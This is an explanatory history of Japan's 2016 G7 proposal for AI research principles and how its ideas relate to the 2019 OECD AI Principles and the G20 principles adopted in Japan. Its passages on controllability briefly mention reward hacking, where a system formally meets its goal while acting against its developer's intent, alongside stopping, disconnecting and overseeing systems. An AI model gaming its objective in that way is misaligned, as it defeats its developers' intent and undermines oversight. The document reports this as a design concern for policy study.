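# Japan and international AI principles, 2016–2019: the G7 at Takamatsu, the OECD and the G20 at Osaka

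## What did Japan propose at Takamatsu in 2016, and what did the G7 agree to?

In April 2016 the Japanese government asked the other members of the Group of Seven (G7) to begin discussing international principles for artificial intelligence (AI) research and development, and gave them a one-page list of eight principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its own AI principles in May 2019, and a month later the Group of Twenty (G20), meeting under Japan's presidency, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's. Japan intended its principles to be soft law, as the OECD and G20 principles are. Soft law consists of guidelines, principles and declarations that governments agree to but that are not legally binding.

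The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The other members suspended Russia from the group in 2014 over Ukraine. Kagawa Prefecture, in its briefing on the 2016 meeting, *Ｇ７香川・高松情報通信大臣会合の概要について*, described the G7 summit as a place where leaders build consensus by talking freely around one table. The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and its declarations are political promises. The presidency rotates each year and the host largely sets the agenda, so one government's interest can be enough to get a subject discussed. The G20 works in much the same way but has a wider membership. In 2019 its members were the European Union and nineteen countries, including China, India and Russia. The OECD is a treaty organisation in Paris with a permanent staff and mostly rich member countries.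 It can adopt binding decisions, but many of its standards are recommendations, which are not legally binding, though members expect one another to try to follow them.

### Why a communications ministry took up AI

The proposal came from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications, broadcasting, the post and local government. MIC hosted the 2016 meeting of G7 ministers for information and communications technology (ICT), which gave it an occasion to make the proposal. It also saw AI as part of its own field. In its *Overview of 2016 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2016), MIC grouped AI with big data and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to the internet) as "new information and communications technologies".

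The ministry had been working on the subject for about a year. In June 2015 a study group under Jun Murai of Keio University recommended that Japan consider principles for the research and development of what it called intelligent ICT. In February 2016 MIC's policy research institute convened a successor panel, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 (the Conference on Networking among AIs). MIC's slides on the panel, *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議について* (2016), list 36 members under Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo, including computer scientists, lawyers and economists. The panel first met on 2 February and published its interim report on 15 April, two weeks before the G7 ministers' meeting, which MIC had marked on the panel's timetable.

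In that interim report, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), the panel defined "AI networking" as the building and improvement of information and communications networks that have AI as a component. It expected this to happen in four stages:

1. Each AI system helps people on its own, perhaps over the internet, without coordinating with other AI systems.
2. AI systems form networks with one another and adjust whole areas of social life automatically, such as traffic or logistics.
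3. The networks draw out people's latent abilities, physical and mental, for instance through links between brains and machines.
4. People and AI network systems coexist, and almost everyone depends on such systems in daily life.

The definition suited a ministry responsible for networks. It left out very little in practice, though it looks narrow. The panel acknowledged that some AI works without a connection, but it expected such systems to be connected in time and pointed out that most already could be. For convenience, it therefore treated AI in general as a component of networks.

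MIC shared AI policy with other ministries. On 18 April, after an instruction from Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, MIC and the ministries for science and for industry set up a joint council to steer AI research, according to the panel's final report, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016). Fewer government bodies were working on AI's social and ethical issues. The Cabinet Office's advisory group on AI and human society did not meet until 30 May, a month after the Takamatsu meeting.

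AI was also in the news. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. MIC wrote in the Japanese edition of its white paper, *平成28年版情報通信白書* (2016), that the result had been a great shock to the world. The Japan Times, reporting on the planned proposal earlier in April, mentioned the match and "concern that AI could eventually pose a threat to humans". The panel had noted similar concerns, including the fear that AI would take people's jobs and end up ruling them. It answered that people still design these systems and write the rules of the game.

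There was also an economic case. The newspaper reported a government estimate that AI would bring Japan about ¥121 trillion by 2045. More precisely, the panel estimated that annual output in 2045 would be that much higher than in a baseline forecast, counting direct effects only. The corresponding gain in real GDP was ¥68 trillion. Both estimates were based on interviews with a handful of experts in each industry, and the extra output ranged from ¥44 trillion using their lowest answers to ¥188 trillion using their highest.

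### The eight principles

At Takamatsu, Japan distributed MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, which gives each of its eight principles one line. The panel had proposed the same eight in much more detail in its interim report, which the right-hand column below draws on.

| Principle | Meaning in the Takamatsu proposal | Examples from the panel's interim report |
|---|---|---|
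| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify how the AI network system behaves | Avoiding "black box" algorithms; recording what a system does |
| User assistance | Take care that the system helps users and gives them suitable opportunities to choose | Well-designed defaults and nudges; universal design |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Emergency stops; limits on access to networks; the choice of goals and reward functions |
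| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | Resistance to cyberattacks, to interference with sensors and to physical attack |
| Safety | Take care that the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties | Reducing hazards at their source |
| Privacy | Take care that the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties | Privacy impact assessments; control over robots entering private spaces; protection of brain data |
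| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development | Study of how to build ethics into machines; safeguards where brains and AI are linked |
| Accountability | Researchers and developers account for their work to users and other stakeholders | Supplying information; talking with those concerned |

MIC wrote "ensuring" for transparency, controllability and security, but used the weaker "giving consideration" for user assistance, safety and privacy. The milder wording covers danger to life, which is a little odd. Neither the paper nor the interim report explains the choice, and it would probably be a mistake to read much into the English of a one-page handout.

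The panel gave more support for controllability than for any other principle. It wanted developers to assess the risk that many different AI systems on one network would produce unintended results, and the risk that a system would malfunction after modifying itself. For remedies, it cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes between limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it is motivated to do. It also cited the research priorities published in 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Early literature on AI safety thus informed the preparation of a G7 paper, although the delegations at Takamatsu saw only a single line about human control.

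The Takamatsu proposal has three limits that matter for what followed. It covers "AI to be networked", which the panel took to mean nearly all AI but which a foreign reader could easily mistake for a special category. It addresses research and development, and so leaves out the companies and public bodies that use finished systems. Finally, MIC did not ask anyone to adopt the eight principles. It said only that "it is necessary to begin discussions and considerations" toward an international guideline, and the panel's final report likewise called the handout a basis for discussion.

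MIC cited the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as a model. The privacy guidelines, which date from 1980, are not binding, but many countries drew on them when writing their data protection laws. Fumio Shimpo, a Keio law professor on the panel, had already based eight principles of robot law on the privacy guidelines' eight basic principles in October 2015, and the panel cited his list as a source for several of its own principles.

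### What the ministers put in writing

The G7's ICT ministers had not met for about twenty years. Several governments sent senior officials instead of ministers, and the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, attended as observers. The meeting adopted a charter of general aims, a joint declaration and an annex to the declaration. No text from the meeting contains the eight principles.

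The G7's Joint Declaration (2016) mentions AI once, in paragraph 27, where the ministers promised to continue encouraging research on emerging technologies such as AI, robotics, big data, 5G mobile networks and the Internet of Things. They planned to ensure that their policies would take account of the "broader societal and economic implications" of such technologies "while remaining technology neutral". The commitment to consider societal implications gave Japan an opening, since MIC wanted to discuss AI's effects on society. Technology neutrality, which means not singling out a particular technology for special treatment, is harder to reconcile with a project to write principles for AI, though perhaps the two don't contradict each other, because a non-binding guideline regulates nothing. In paragraph 32 the ministers also welcomed initiatives to assess the social and economic impact of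 ICT in general.

The idea of principles appears only in the G7's annex, "G7 Opportunities for Collaboration". Under innovation, Japan, Germany and Italy "welcome collaboration to study" services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robotics. The study would involve discussing and sharing information on "possible principles in development of networked AI" and on its social and economic impacts. The item does not name Canada, France, the United Kingdom, the United States or the European Union.

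The annex lists projects that individual members wanted to advertise, and most entries have a single sponsor. Italy invited partners to help digitise cultural heritage, Canada promoted a student exchange, and the United Kingdom promoted its 5G research centre in Surrey. An item with three sponsors therefore had more than most. The members as a whole undertook only to share information on the listed projects, and encouraged one another "to consider expanding collaboration". A member's absence from an item's sponsors does not prove a lack of interest. On 3 May, three days after the meeting closed, the White House announced its own inquiry into the benefits and risks of AI, with four public workshops, including one on safety and control.

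### What the participants said

Sanae Takaichi, then the minister in charge of MIC and prime minister since October 2025, gave AI a prominent place at the closing press conference. According to MIC's transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), she said "it is said that its functionality will some day match human intelligence", and later added "that's what people say". This is more guarded than the prediction of human-level AI often attributed to her. It was close to the position of MIC's own advisers. Most members of the 2015 study group had doubted that AI would match humans in every respect by 2045, but accepted that it might surpass them in the longer run.

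Takaichi concluded from the forecast that the G7 should take the lead. She told reporters that it should work with the OECD, the ITU and other international organisations to assess AI's impact and draw up principles for its development, with industry, government and academia all taking part. Asked what Japan itself would do, she said that Japan, Germany and the OECD would lead the assessment.

When the heads of the other delegations gave their impressions of the meeting, none mentioned AI, not even the German and Italian representatives, whose governments had put their names to the AI item. They talked about the free flow of data, the security of connected devices and the goal of bringing another 1.5 billion people online by 2020.

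The only visitor who spoke about AI was Ed Vaizey, the British minister for culture and the digital economy, and he did so only because a reporter from the Kyodo news agency asked what he thought of international rules for developing it. Vaizey praised the Japanese government's "very sensible approach" in raising the matter and in thinking about "a set of ethical principles" for AI research and applications. He said the meeting had pushed AI further up his own government's agenda and that Britain would like to work with Japan on refining the principles. Britain was missing from the annex item, and although Vaizey's answer was warm, he was being courteous to a Japanese journalist at a Japanese event and committed Britain to no particular step.

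### Did the G7 agree?

MIC's description of the outcome became firmer over time. Its press release of 30 April, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology in Takamatsu* (2016), said that the ministers "agreed" to strengthen cooperation on the Internet of Things, but that Japan "proposed" an analysis of AI networking that would lead to a discussion of development principles. The ministry's summary page, *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), made the same distinction. By 20 June the panel was writing that the other countries had expressed approval of Takaichi's proposal. In March 2018 an MIC official, Yukiko Tsuchiya, wrote in *Towards AI Network Society* (2018) that the participating countries had "agreed to" the proposal.

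These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look if we consider what Takaichi proposed. According to the panel, she suggested that the G7 countries play the central role in international discussions on AI networking, including the development of principles, with help from the OECD and the involvement of business, universities and civil society. A government could support that in the meeting without wanting it mentioned in the declaration or joining a study. The Japan Times's report that Takaichi told the press after the first day that the others had generally supported her call for further discussion fits this reading. Vaizey's reply is at least one example of support from outside the Japanese government.

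The other delegations probably approved of holding discussions, though the evidence for this comes mostly from the host. There is no sign that they accepted the eight principles or promised to write any. Tsuchiya's slide, read closely, is compatible with this, since she defined the proposal as one to lead discussions with a guideline in view. She also described the intended framework as "non-regulatory and non-binding". Those words are not in the Takamatsu proposal, and they may reflect what Takaichi told the meeting or how MIC had come to present the idea by 2018. The same slides include the nine draft principles that MIC's experts published in July 2017, with technological neutrality listed among the basic philosophies.

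Within weeks, on 20 May, the Japanese cabinet revised its national IT strategy to promote continuing discussion, at home and abroad, of principles for AI research that other countries could refer to. It repeated the commitment in its growth strategy of 2 June, which named transparency and controllability as examples of what developers should consider. The IT strategy's timetable, which ran to fiscal year 2021, assigned the work to MIC and the Cabinet Office.

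## How did the proposal reach the OECD, and how much of it is in the OECD AI Principles?

After Takamatsu, MIC wanted a fuller text for the G7 and the OECD to discuss. It gave the job to a new panel, ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 (the Conference toward AI Network Society), which worked on the draft from October 2016 to May 2017. Osamu Sudo was again the chair, and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University led the subgroup on development principles. The panel's *報告書2017（案）* (2017) lists members including executives from Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu and the American companies Google, Microsoft and IBM. The panel published its draft guidelines for AI developers on 28 July 2017.

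### The 2017 draft guidelines

The draft opens with five "basic philosophies", which Tsuchiya summarised in her slides: society should remain human-centred; stakeholders should share the guidelines internationally as non-binding soft law; benefits and risks should be balanced; the guidelines should be neutral between technologies and not burden developers excessively; and the guidelines should be revised continually.

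Of the nine principles that follow, eight are from the Takamatsu proposal. The ninth is collaboration, under which developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with others. In its commentary, the panel mentioned common data formats, open interfaces and fair licensing of patents essential to a standard, which are all familiar concerns for a telecommunications ministry.

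The panel also softened some of the original wording. At Takamatsu, MIC had written of "ensuring" transparency, controllability and security. The English text, which the OECD reproduces in its database of national policies as *AI R&D Guidelines*, says only that developers should "pay attention to" them.

The commentary on controllability is more concrete. In a Japanese working version of the draft, the panel advised developers to test systems before release, for instance in a laboratory or a secure sandbox. It gave the example of "reward hacking", in which a system formally achieves its goal while acting against its developer's intention. The panel took this example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It also wanted supervision to work in practice, whether by humans or by other trustworthy AI systems, and listed stopping the system, disconnecting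 it from the network and repairing it as possible responses to problems.

Most of the panel's members wanted the definition of AI to cover autonomous systems and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to handle a wide range of tasks as people do. A minority thought this unnecessary because such systems seemed a long way off, and feared that it would restrict research. The panel aimed the draft mainly at the specialised AI then in use, but worded the definition so that it could include later systems.

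### Objections at home

MIC held a public consultation that closed on 31 January 2017, before the panel had settled the draft. The business association JANE argued that innovation in AI needs a free and open environment, and asked how AI differs from existing information systems. The panel replied to eighteen points from the consultation, conceding some but not others.

The panel's largest concession was on enforcement. The consultation paper had suggested that an independent body might certify AI systems against the principles, using information that developers volunteered. Critics said this would discourage development, and the panel deleted the idea, explaining that readers might mistake it for a compulsory public scheme. The panel also exempted research in secure sandboxes after a complaint that the exemption for "closed spaces" ignored cloud computing. It refused to limit the guidelines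 to non-autonomous AI.

One respondent objected that the controllability principle was barely feasible because nobody knew whether AI could be stopped safely. The panel answered that the principles were not standards to be met, and that developers should attend to controllability as far as their technology allowed and account for what they had done, including the limits of their control. That is a reasonable answer for a voluntary guideline, but it means a developer could follow the principle while releasing a system it could not reliably stop, as long as it disclosed this.

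The panel at first avoided defining AI because researchers had no agreed definition. It added one in response to the consultation, and this drew sharper criticism. The draft defines AI software as software that can change its own outputs or program during use, by learning from data, information or knowledge, or in similar ways. In May 2018 the Tokyo machine-learning company Preferred Networks, in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), pointed out that ordinary software does this too. Its example was the program that people use to type Japanese. The user enters a word phonetically and picks from the several ways of writing it in characters that the program offers. The program records the choice and moves it up the list, so the same keystrokes later produce a different display. Because its output has changed through use, the program meets the definition, as do shopping sites that adapt to each customer.

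Preferred Networks did not conclude that such programs should be exempt from all principles. It wanted the government to specify whether it was regulating information systems in general, systems built with statistical machine learning, or a hypothetical general intelligence. Each has different risks, and an argument about one could mislead when applied to another. The company made this point to the Cabinet Office, which was by then preparing its own principles, so the panel did not address it in its 2017 replies.

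The criticism seems right about the definition, although the practical harm was probably small. The panel limited its transparency principle, for example, to systems that might affect life, liberty, privacy or property, which would exclude most text-input programs. The definition may also have been too narrow, because a neural network that its developer trains once and then leaves fixed does not change through use, yet the panel gave machine-learning software as its example of AI. The OECD's current definition avoids this problem by treating adaptiveness after deployment as something that varies between systems. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

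Kozuka's 2018 article in the Journal of Japanese Law, *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, called the draft "state-induced self-regulation", meaning that the government organises the writing of norms that industry then applies to itself. The draft does not say who is liable when a system causes harm, or what happens to a developer who ignores the principles. Kozuka suspected that its emphasis on explanation could shift risk to users, since a developer who had explained how a system worked might seem to have done enough. He suggested that the state took part to offer developers a "safe harbour". Following the guidelines might not exempt them from liability, but it would help to show good faith. For products sold worldwide, a safe harbour would be more useful if other countries recognised it, which gave Japan a practical reason to seek international agreement.

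### From Turin to the OECD Council

The G7 ICT and industry ministers met at Turin in September 2017, under Italy's presidency. They gave AI far more space than the ministers at Takamatsu had, and declared a shared "vision of human-centric A.I." In an annex, which Tsuchiya quoted, they described later events as "building on the debate initiated by" the Takamatsu meeting, and mentioned the Japanese panel's guidelines as an example. This is good evidence that Japan started the G7's discussion, because it comes from the G7 ministers collectively. However, they did not endorse the nine principles, and recognised only a need for more discussion and sharing of information.

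MIC had already planned its approach to the OECD. A timetable in 総務省's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017), dated January 2017, includes a forum to be held jointly with the OECD. The two bodies held a conference in Paris on 26–27 October 2017, and Kozuka reported that two members of the panel presented the draft guidelines there. The OECD therefore had the Japanese text at least six months before it decided to write principles.

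That decision came in May 2018, when the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form the expert group known as AIGO. In June the G7 leaders, meeting in Canada, adopted the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, which promised to promote human-centric AI. The subject had now moved from ministers to heads of government, but the Charlevoix text came too late to have prompted the OECD's decision.

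AIGO had more than 50 experts from governments, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Its chair was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the digital policy committee. The OECD lists Sudo and Hirano, who led the drafting of Japan's own guidelines, as Japan's members. It lists Kentaro Kotsuki, a director at MIC's policy research institute, among the other contributors. Other participants included officials from the United States, the European Commission and Russia, and staff of Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI. The OECD's list does not record who proposed which wording.

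The committee drafted a Recommendation based on AIGO's final document and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries had adhered to it.

Meanwhile, the Cabinet Office had taken over work on AI principles in Japan. It set up a study group in April 2018, received MIC's draft for discussion, and published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野 2024), a presentation by an official of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), dates them two months before the OECD's Recommendation. But the two projects overlapped, since AIGO had finished meeting by February. The seven Social Principles include education, fair competition and innovation. Neither controllability nor user assistance has its own heading, so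 the government had moved away from MIC's list.

### The two texts compared

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five value-based principles and five recommendations to governments. The table compares Japan's nine principles with the 2019 wording, as quoted in an OECD (2024) report on the Recommendation's first five years, and shows what the May 2024 revision changed.

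| Japan's draft, 2017 | Closest OECD text, 2019 | Result in 2019 | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | None of the five principles; governments should support open datasets, partly to improve interoperability | Dropped as a duty of developers | Governments should foster an interoperable AI ecosystem |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability; traceability, under robustness | Carried over and extended: people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to challenge its outcomes | More detail on what to disclose; traceability moves to accountability |
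| Controllability | "Capacity for human determination", as one possible safeguard; risk management | Weakened; no heading and no mention of stopping a system | Human oversight; mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system |
| Safety | Robustness, security and safety | Carried over | Extended by the new mechanisms |
| Security | Robustness, security and safety | Carried over | Security risks named alongside safety risks |
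| Privacy | Human-centred values and fairness; risk management | Carried over without its own heading | Privacy added to the heading on rights and values |
| Ethics | Human-centred values and fairness | Dignity and autonomy carried over, with human rights, democracy and labour rights added | Misinformation and misuse added |
| User assistance | Parts of transparency and of inclusive growth | Mostly dropped | No real restoration |
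| Accountability | Accountability | Carried over with a stronger meaning | Traceability, risk management and responsible business conduct added |

The OECD Principles dropped more of user assistance than of any other part of the proposal. The panel had asked developers for interfaces that are easy to operate, sensible default settings, understandable options, warnings in emergencies and designs that vulnerable people could use. The OECD's transparency principle covers giving people information and a way to contest a result, but not making products easy to use or offering people choices as they use them. The Recommendation leaves the task of helping people use AI effectively mainly to governments, through training.

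The meaning of accountability changed in a way that bears on Kozuka's criticism. The Japanese panel took it to mean informing users and listening to those affected. The OECD text holds AI actors accountable for the "proper functioning" of their systems, so an explanation alone would not be enough. The Recommendation is still soft law and does not settle who pays for damage.

The OECD principles also cover more people. Japan's were written for developers, including companies that provide services with AI they have built. MIC covered users in separate guidelines, completed in August 2019. The OECD principles address everyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, from design to retirement, including organisations that only deploy it. The OECD also added a principle on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, although Japan's first philosophy had already said that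 everyone should share in the benefits. Japan's principles have no equivalent to the OECD's recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and support for displaced workers.

On controllability, the Recommendation has since 2024 called for mechanisms so that systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely". The OECD attributed this change to discussion of humans losing control of AI, a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. The wording closely resembles the stopping, disconnection and repair in Japan's 2017 draft, and a Japanese delegate may have helped with it, but the resemblance alone does not show that the provision came from the draft.

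### What the overlap can prove

In *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方について* (2024), Japan's MIC and METI wrote that the country had led the discussion of AI ahead of the rest of the world, citing Takamatsu and the Social Principles. The Turin annex supports this claim for the G7, but leading the discussion does not establish that the OECD text descends from the Takamatsu proposal. The OECD's own history of the Recommendation begins with a forum it held in November 2016 and omits Takamatsu.

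South Korea has a claim as well. According to the OECD (2021), Vice Minister Cho said at a 2021 event that his government supported that Korea "played an important role in the development of the AI Principles", and pointed to its chairmanship of both the committee and the expert group. This doesn't establish authorship either, because a chair can influence a text without writing much of it. But Korea chaired the meetings that produced the principles, whereas Japan's best evidence concerns the two years before them.

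The overlap is weak evidence of Japanese influence, because similar ideas were available from many sources. In 2017 the Japanese panel listed several, including the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles and *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE. An IEEE representative also sat on AIGO. Some of the influence may have run from the OECD to Japan. MIC had modelled its proposal partly on the OECD's older guidelines on privacy and security, so those subjects would probably have appeared in an OECD text on AI without Japan's help.

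Features distinctive to Japan's list would be better evidence of its influence than common ones. If AIGO had started from that list, its text would probably show some trace of AI networking, collaboration between systems or user assistance. The OECD dropped or reduced these but kept transparency, safety, privacy and accountability, which almost any drafter would have included. This counts against the idea that the OECD edited the Japanese draft. Japan could still have had a less visible influence, for example if Sudo and Hirano persuaded colleagues to keep an idea or phrase it differently. Successive drafts or minutes from AIGO's four meetings could show whether they did.

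Later descriptions can obscure which text came first. The OECD's 2024 report cites Japan's 2017 guidelines as an example of national guidelines "largely aligned with the OECD AI Principles", which did not exist until 2019. The database entry tags the Japanese guidelines with nine of the OECD's ten principles and recommendations. Both classifications confirm that the texts are compatible, but neither is evidence that one was derived from the other.

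The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in May 2023, extends the Japanese account to generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. The G7 published the resulting policy framework that December. The process is connected to Takamatsu mostly by method, since Japan again used its turn as host to put AI before the G7. Its connection with the OECD text is easier to document because the OECD recorded what it used. For its 2024 review, the OECD sent governments questions about advanced AI drawn from a questionnaire for the Hiroshima process, and it cited the G7's priorities when it proposed adding misinformation to the principles. Those priorities belonged to all the G7 members.

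## What did the G20 adopt in 2019, and what does it ask of its members?

The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and adopted the G20 AI Principles as an annex to their statement. The leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June and mentioned the principles in part of a sentence in their declaration. Accounts of the principles often merge the two meetings.

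In the G20's *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), the ministers declared themselves "committed to a human-centered approach to AI, guided by the G20 AI Principles", and added that the principles "are non-binding". In the annex, the G20 "supports" five principles for trustworthy AI but only "takes note of" five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging them without approving them. In the G20's *Osaka Leaders' Declaration* (2019), the leaders "commit to" the same approach but only "welcome" the principles, which they also describe as non-binding.

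Human rights and democracy are mentioned only in the annex, not in the leaders' passage on AI or the ministers' own paragraphs on the subject.

### Members outside the OECD text

The meetings in Japan mattered largely because some G20 members had not already accepted the OECD's Recommendation. Only thirteen of the G20's nineteen countries appear on the OECD's early list of adherents: eleven OECD members, plus Argentina and Brazil. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which together have roughly two-fifths of the world's population, do not. As the Tsukuba meeting opened, The Japan Times (2019) reported that attention was on whether the ministers could agree on the OECD's guidelines, which call for respect for "human rights, democratic values and diversity".

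Science|Business' *Step by step, world leaders strive to find consensus on AI development* (2019) gives the fullest account of the negotiation. Senior Japanese officials travelled widely to gather support for the OECD's principles, and participants described Japan as a broker. The United States and China, unlikely allies, both argued for economic growth and national autonomy. The European Union and Canada pressed for international coordination to protect privacy and social solidarity.

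The outlet reported only one change of wording. An earlier draft described the G20's text as "based on" the OECD's work, and the final version uses "drawn from" instead. China, Russia and other members outside the OECD did not want to appear to endorse a statement from an organisation they did not belong to. They accepted the language on human rights and democratic values unaltered and, as far as the reporting goes, objected only to how the text credited the OECD.

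Why they accepted the rest is less clear, especially in Russia's case. China's science ministry released its own AI principles that same June. Their eight headings include fairness, privacy, and safety and controllability, but not human rights or democracy. At a meeting in Berlin that November, transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Chinese speaker said that China's concepts were similar to those under discussion and that China also stressed development and poverty reduction. China would have given up little by accepting a non-binding text that mostly resembled its own.

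The new name seems to have suited China, which could cite the principles as the G20's without mentioning the OECD. In November 2020 President Xi Jinping proposed a meeting on AI "to advance the G20 AI Principles", according to *Xi Jinping Attends Session I of 15th G20 Leaders' Summit* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2020).

A State Department official told Science|Business that the OECD was "our preferred venue" for further work because it is an economic organisation, and that the United States saw no need for a treaty. Canada and France wanted an international body to oversee AI, perhaps like the United Nations' panel on climate change. These governments could therefore all accept the same non-binding text while disagreeing about what should follow it.

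### The annex and the OECD text compared

Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who led the G20 discussions on AI, chaired the Berlin session. When an OECD official called the two sets of principles similar, he corrected her: "actually, they are identical". He was right about the ten numbered clauses, which differ only in American spelling and a few points of punctuation, but the text around them is not the same.

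| Part of the text | OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | G20 annex, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and earlier OECD standards | Omitted |
| Definitions | AI system, AI system lifecycle, AI knowledge, AI actors, stakeholders | Omitted |
| Opening of Section 1 | The Council "recommends" that adherents "promote and implement" the principles, and "calls on" AI actors to do the same | The G20 "supports" the principles |
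| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Stakeholders should pursue good outcomes for people and the planet | Same |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Same |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | AI actors should give people information and a way to challenge outcomes | Same |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Systems should work safely; AI actors should keep them traceable and manage risks | Same |
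| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors should be accountable for systems working properly | Same |
| Opening of Section 2 | The Council "recommends" that adherents implement what follows, with special attention to smaller firms | The G20 "takes note of" what follows |
| 2.1 Research and development | Governments should consider long-term investment in research and open datasets | Same |
| 2.2 Digital ecosystem | Governments should foster infrastructure and ways of sharing data and knowledge | Same |
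| 2.3 Policy environment | Governments should consider controlled testing, and review their regulations | Same |
| 2.4 Skills and jobs | Governments should train people and support displaced workers | Same |
| 2.5 International cooperation | Governments should work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora" | Same, including the reference to the OECD |
| Closing instructions | An OECD committee should monitor implementation and report within five years | Omitted |

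The omissions weaken the text considerably. OECD Recommendations are soft law too, but the OECD says they have "great moral force", and a member that does not intend to implement one usually abstains. The G20 has no such custom, and nobody is assigned to monitor its annex.

The change of verbs also matters because the G20 governments gave the stronger verb to Section 1, which mainly concerns the conduct of AI actors and other stakeholders, and the weaker one to Section 2, which is about what governments should do. They also left out a separate sentence in which the OECD told governments to promote and implement the Section 1 principles. The ministers did describe Section 2 as "guidance for consideration by policy makers". They asked for special attention to developing countries and underrepresented populations, where the OECD had singled out smaller firms, but they mentioned smaller firms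 elsewhere in the statement.

The G20 annex omits the OECD's definitions, including its broad definition of AI actors, which covers a government department that deploys a system. A reader of the annex could therefore take "AI actors" to mean only companies. The OECD's *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), a background report for the next G20 presidency, explains the key terms in its own annex, but the report does not necessarily represent the members' official views.

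### What clause 1.2 would require

Suppose a national police force wants to use facial recognition to find suspects in crowds. Under the OECD's definition, the force is an AI actor, so the clause on human-centred values applies to it directly. The force should respect human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination, throughout the system's life, and put safeguards in place, "such as capacity for human determination", that suit the context and the state of the art.

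The OECD's report mentions several safeguards, including human rights impact assessments, a "human in the loop" and codes of conduct. The police could comply by assessing the effect on people's rights before buying the system, checking whether it misidentifies some ethnic groups more often than others, and having an officer review each match before anyone is stopped. They could probably also comply by taking somewhat different steps, since the clause prescribes no particular safeguard. The government could require these steps of every police force by law, but the annex does not oblige it to.

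Using the same cameras to pick out members of a minority and detain them without trial would be a clear breach. At the Berlin session, five months after Osaka, the State Department official Robert Strayer accused China of using facial recognition to identify people whom it then sent to camps. He said that more than a million were being held "without any due process". China has described the camps as vocational training centres. If Strayer was right, the conduct would violate the clause on any ordinary reading, because the clause allows safeguards to vary with the context but does not qualify respect for human rights in that way.

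The G20 has no procedure for deciding whether Strayer was right, no body to investigate a complaint and no penalty to impose. In the same speech, Strayer praised Japan for the G20 principles but did not accuse China of breaking a promise it had made at Osaka. He presented the OECD principles as the shared values of democracies, and China as an example of the alternative.

Other cases would be harder to judge even with a tribunal. The annex does not define "democratic values", and China's government calls its own system democratic.

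### The text after Osaka

Under the next presidency, Saudi Arabia's, the G20 (2020) digital economy ministers said in their Riyadh declaration that they "support" the principles, and they named both sections. The G20 had previously only noted the recommendations to governments. The ministers also promised action for the first time: "We each commit to advance the G20 AI Principles, in accordance with national priorities." The final phrase lets each government decide how much the promise requires.

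The ministers attached a list of national policies as examples and warned that inclusion did not imply the G20's endorsement. The list came from the survey behind the OECD's report, which seventeen G20 countries and the European Commission answered. Each could name up to two policies that "aim at, or have the effect of" supporting the five principles, and up to two more for the recommendations. A policy could therefore qualify even if its government had not written it with the G20 in mind. Several were older than the G20 text, including South Korea's ethics guidelines of 2018 and Canada's directive on automated decisions of March 2019.

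The OECD also classified the answers generously. It put Russia's national AI strategy under human-centred values and fairness because the strategy included work on ethical rules, although most of its listed objectives concerned research, software, data, hardware and skilled staff. The OECD found no specific initiatives to list under two of the five principles, the one on robustness, security and safety and the one on accountability, though some broader strategies and research programmes touched on them.

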